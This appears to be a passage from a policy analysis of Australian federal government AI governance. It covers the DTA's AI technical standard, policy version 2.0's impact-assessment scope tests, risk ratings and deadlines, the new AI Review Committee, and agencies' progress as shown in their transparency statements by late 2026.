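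To increase oversight, the committee recommended a permanent parliamentary committee, established by law, that would approve rules on public sector AI and report each year on how the government used it. The new committee would oversee the system as a whole and would not necessarily review individual projects. In October 2025, the inquiry's *Government Response* page still listed no reply from the government.

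## The mandatory assessment and the technical standard that followed

In mid-2025, after the pilot but before reporting on it, the DTA published a technical standard for AI systems. Many questions in the draft assessment asked whether an agency had a plan or process, and the standard describes how an agency would carry one out.

### The AI technical standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) covers eight stages of an AI system's life: design, data, train, evaluate, integrate, deploy, monitor and decommission. Some practices, such as managing bias, apply at every stage. The standard has 42 statements of what agencies need to do and 148 criteria for doing it, of which 90 are required and 58 recommended. Each criterion has explanatory notes, which are mostly optional.

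Statement 3, for example, covers people's skills and requires agencies to assign AI roles to a suitably mixed team and to train staff and users regularly. It also recommends, but does not require, that agencies stop staff relying on AI too much or too little, and its notes suggest peer reviews and random audits. An agency whose managers check an AI's ranking of job applicants would have good reason to run such audits, but it could meet the standard without them. It would still have to monitor how well people and the system work together.

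The criteria marked "required" are those an agency must meet to comply with the standard. When the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced the standard on 31 July, it "encouraged" agencies to apply it, and the updated AI policy lists it as a related framework. The standard therefore doesn't bind agencies by itself, though some of its required criteria reflect laws and policies that do.

Agencies also have less control over systems they buy. When a supplier largely builds and runs a product, the DTA treats the standard's statements on data, training, evaluation, integration and deployment as conditional, because the agency may need the supplier's agreement to carry them out. If an agency fine-tunes a supplier's model (trains it further for a particular task), the agency becomes responsible for applying the standard.

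The standard is most useful for the assessment's questions on testing and monitoring. In its guidance to the 2025 tool, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests specific, verifiable acceptance criteria, a test plan and a test report, and tells officers to describe how they will monitor the system. An agency following the standard would choose its measures during design, test for bias and performance before deployment, and keep checking the same measures afterwards. The officer could use those results as evidence. If testing hasn't started, the officer can outline a plan, so an early version of the assessment may contain no results.

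The DTA later issued an addendum on agentic AI, meaning systems that can plan tasks and take actions themselves. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes it as best-practice guidance that leaves the standard's existing requirements in place.

### Who has to assess, and what

Version 2.0 of the AI policy, which took effect on 15 December 2025, requires the assessment. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, the policy binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities, the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. It only encourages government bodies with a separate legal identity to apply it. Defence and the national intelligence community are exempt. The intelligence exemption covers the intelligence functions of the federal police and the Department of Home Affairs, but not the rest of their work.

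Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, a chapter of the policy, agencies must check every new use case against five tests during the design phase and document the result. The use case is in scope if it meets any of them:

1. The use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm to people, organisations, the environment or the collective rights of cultural groups, including First Nations peoples.
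2. The AI will materially influence administrative decisions that affect any of these.
3. The public might interact directly with the AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human review.
4. The agency or supplier designed the AI to use personal, sensitive or security classified information.
5. The DTA directs that the use case has elevated risk.

The draft's A$10 million cost test is gone, and the test about data is new. Agencies could interpret the data test differently. Letters from the public usually contain personal information, so one agency could reasonably decide that a tool for summarising them was designed to use that information. Another might call the same tool a general summariser and leave it out of scope, unless it met one of the other tests.

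Grammar checkers and other incidental uses are out of scope if they meet none of the tests. An agency that adopts an out-of-scope use must check it again if its scope, usage or operation changes materially.

An appendix to the Digital Transformation Agency's policy exempts early experiments that meet three conditions. The experiments must not commit the agency to the use case or to later design decisions, risk harming anyone, or create or worsen privacy or security risks. The policy omits the draft's condition on how agencies could use an experiment's outputs, so a team might be able to use them in policy advice if it judged that no harm could result. Agencies "should" apply the policy once they are likely to proceed, which is weaker than a requirement.

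### General tools and internal processes

Staff can use a general-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot for dozens of tasks. An agency can treat the whole tool as one complex use case and govern it according to its riskiest use. It can instead give each use its own risk rating and accountable owner, and enter each one that is in scope in an internal register.

The first choice is simpler, but a single risky use brings stricter governance for all the others. The second allows lighter treatment of low-risk uses, but the agency has to know how its staff use the tool. This could be difficult for an organisation like the Tax Office, which had no complete list of its uses of AI when the auditors examined it.

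Agencies can also replace the 2025 tool with an internal process. The process must include everything in the tool, work consistently, and give the same or a higher result for both inherent and residual risk. The Digital Transformation Agency also requires agencies to be able to revise the process whenever the tool changes. Running some use cases through both would be the obvious way to compare their ratings, but the policy doesn't require this.

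The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), says in its transparency statement of 27 February 2026 that its own assessment process includes all provisions of the tool. Its AI board assesses use cases, and it reports any high-risk ones to the DTA.

### Two deadlines

Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to implement the assessment requirement. The policy requires them to "begin" assessments within 12 months, so they need a working process by that date but don't need to have finished every assessment. Once the process applies to a new use case, the agency must start the assessment at the design stage, then finish it and apply the agreed risk treatments before deployment.

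Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to decide which of their unassessed existing use cases are in scope and carry out all the relevant duties. This is about sixteen and a half months after the policy took effect, within the 18-month maximum that the pilot report suggested. Until then, these systems can continue to affect people without an assessment.

### What each rating triggers

The highest inherent risk rating determines what the agency has to do:

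| Overall rating | Assessment | Additional governance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Can end at section 4 if the approving officer agrees | None |
| Medium | Full assessment | The agency should consider oversight by a board or senior executive |
| High | Full assessment | The agency must report to its accountable official, put a board or senior executive in charge of governance, report to the DTA once it decides to deploy, and review the use case at least every 12 months |

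Agencies record all in-scope use cases, including low-risk ones, on the internal register. They must monitor each use case after deployment and re-validate its assessment (check and update it) after any material change. The Digital Transformation Agency also requires the relevant officer or governance body to approve any resulting changes to the assessment. Re-validating after a material change is easier to manage than the draft's review at every lifecycle stage, but someone has to notice the change and decide that it is material.

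An agency's duties differ most between medium-risk and high-risk uses. It can consider extra oversight for a medium-risk use and decide against it, but it must have that oversight for a high-risk use. Because these duties depend on inherent risk, adding safeguards doesn't remove them.

The policy doesn't require agencies to report low or medium ratings to the DTA, so the DTA may never hear of a high-risk use that an inexperienced officer rates as low.

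### The job-applicant tool under the new rules

During design, the agency records that the tool for ranking job applicants is in scope, names an accountable use case owner and adds the tool to its register. If the officer rates the tool medium-risk, as in the earlier example, the agency should also consider having a board or senior executive oversee it.

If the officer instead expects tangible harm to several communities, the consequence is major, and a possible risk with major consequences is rated high on the draft's matrix. The agency must give its accountable official the reasons for the rating, the proposed mitigations and the residual risks. A board or senior executive governs the project from then on.

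Before launch, the agency finishes the assessment and puts the agreed treatments in place, including a manager's review of every ranking. Once the agency decides to deploy the tool, its accountable official reports the tool to the DTA, which doesn't have to approve it. At least every 12 months, the agency has to review whether the tool is working as intended and the risks are under control, and report the results to its board or executive.

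If the agency later wants to use the same tool to rank staff for promotion, it has to re-validate the assessment, because this changes the tool's scope. It also has to watch for changes it didn't make, such as a supplier's update to the model that could alter the rankings. The DTA therefore suggests contracts that require suppliers to provide information about updates.

### What changed in the form

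The 2025 tool has 12 sections. The first four make up the threshold assessment, with the officer's recommendation and the approving officer's decision now in a section of their own. Sections 5 to 11 cover fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, transparency, contestability, human-centred values and accountability. Section 12 summarises residual risk.

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) also dropped the legal sign-off that no pilot agency had completed. Instead, the officer uses several parts of the form to record the law relevant to the use case and any advice the agency sought. The DTA's guidance covers discrimination law under fairness and the Privacy Act under privacy. Section 1 includes a question for agencies that plan to automate administrative decisions made under an Act. Such automation generally requires express legal authority. The experts listed in that section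 may include lawyers.

For most medium and high risks, the officer "may also consider" getting legal advice before starting the full assessment. The guidance is firmer about automating decisions under an Act, for which agencies "should" obtain advice. Dropping the sign-off removes a step that stalled assessments in the pilot, but the new form relies much more on officers to recognise a legal problem. That reliance is risky, given that Robodebt was unlawful.

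The guidance is more helpful on weak human review. It recommends reminding users of a system's limitations, exchanging feedback with them, and giving them options to choose from instead of a single answer. The ranking tool, for instance, might show managers the strengths of several applicants side by side instead of a finished ranking. The DTA also recommends examining how people use a system. If managers almost never depart from the AI's ranking, their review may be a weak safeguard.

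Officers who buy a model also have many points to check, including how the supplier tested it, who is liable if it fails, and whether advertising or sponsorship could influence its answers.

The guidance opens with a warning not to treat the tool as legal advice or as authorisation for a proposed use of AI. The approving officer endorses the assessment, but the agency remains responsible for deciding whether to go ahead and for having the legal power to do so.

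### The AI Review Committee

The government decided to create a central review body for high-risk uses, although the DTA's pilot report had found no strong evidence for one. Four days after that report came out, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) described a new public service AI plan under which "high-risk use cases will be sent to a new AI Review Committee". In December the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) promised more details in the first quarter of 2026. It announced the committee's members on 22 June.

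According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), the committee gives non-binding advice before deployment on new use cases that have a high residual risk or that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. It can also examine serious AI incidents after the agency has finished its own response. The DTA's chief executive chairs the six members, all from within the federal government. They include the Privacy Commissioner, the head of the AI Safety Institute and the Tax Office's chief data officer.

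The committee's main trigger is narrower than the policy's. The duties in the table apply to any use case with a high inherent risk, but the committee need not see it if the agency concludes that its safeguards reduce the risk to medium. With the ranking tool, the agency would only have to judge that the manager's review made discrimination unlikely instead of possible, because the draft's matrix rates an unlikely risk with major consequences as medium. An agency that is confident in its own safeguards can therefore keep a project from the committee, much as it could avoid the full assessment under the draft. Independent reviewers would be most useful for checking that judgement.

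Existing systems, such as the Tax Office's unassessed models, also fall outside the committee's main work unless they cause a serious incident.

In the AI plan's list of deliverables, the Digital Transformation Agency says the committee would first review one or two high-risk projects and eventually all high-risk cases. It would meet every six weeks and give agencies written advice. The plan also included adding the new procedure to the AI policy and the 2025 tool. In July 2026, however, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) was still at version 2.0, whose assessment requirements don't mention the committee or require agencies to refer anything to it.

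### How agencies stood in late 2026

The best public evidence of agencies' progress is in their transparency statements. In March 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) collected these in a central register, which makes them easier to find and compare. But the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* doesn't require agencies to list individual use cases. A statement can describe an agency's assessment process without including the number of assessments done or their ratings.

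The statements suggest that several agencies were still building the systems that assessment depends on. The APS AI Tracker, a website that follows changes in the statements, uses language models to write summaries, which may contain mistakes. According to the tracker's *Department of Social Services*, the department had published an AI strategy by September 2026 but was still developing its use case register and its arrangements for accountable owners. It had already committed to assessing the risk, legal, privacy and security aspects of every proposed use before approving it, which goes further than the policy does on legal review.

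The Administrative Review Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, seems to have progressed later but more quickly. In June 2026 it was still working on its register and use case owners, both due by 1 December. The APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal* page shows both as complete in the latest statement, which also requires impact assessments for in-scope uses. The tribunal moved the deadline for its wider work on putting responsible AI into practice to 15 December.

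Other agencies had registers earlier. The APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* page shows one in place by April, and its *Department of Home Affairs* page describes a registry of operational AI with risk controls. A register helps an agency find what it needs to assess, but it doesn't show that anyone has done the assessments.

Some agencies' statements still referred to the draft after the 2025 tool replaced it. The Department of Finance says it applies both, along with the technical standard. In June 2026, six months after the replacement, the Digital Transformation Agency's (DTA) own statement still described using the draft for new AI use cases. The web page could be outdated. If it described the DTA's actual practice, the agency was still using a form whose flaws it had identified and tried to fix.
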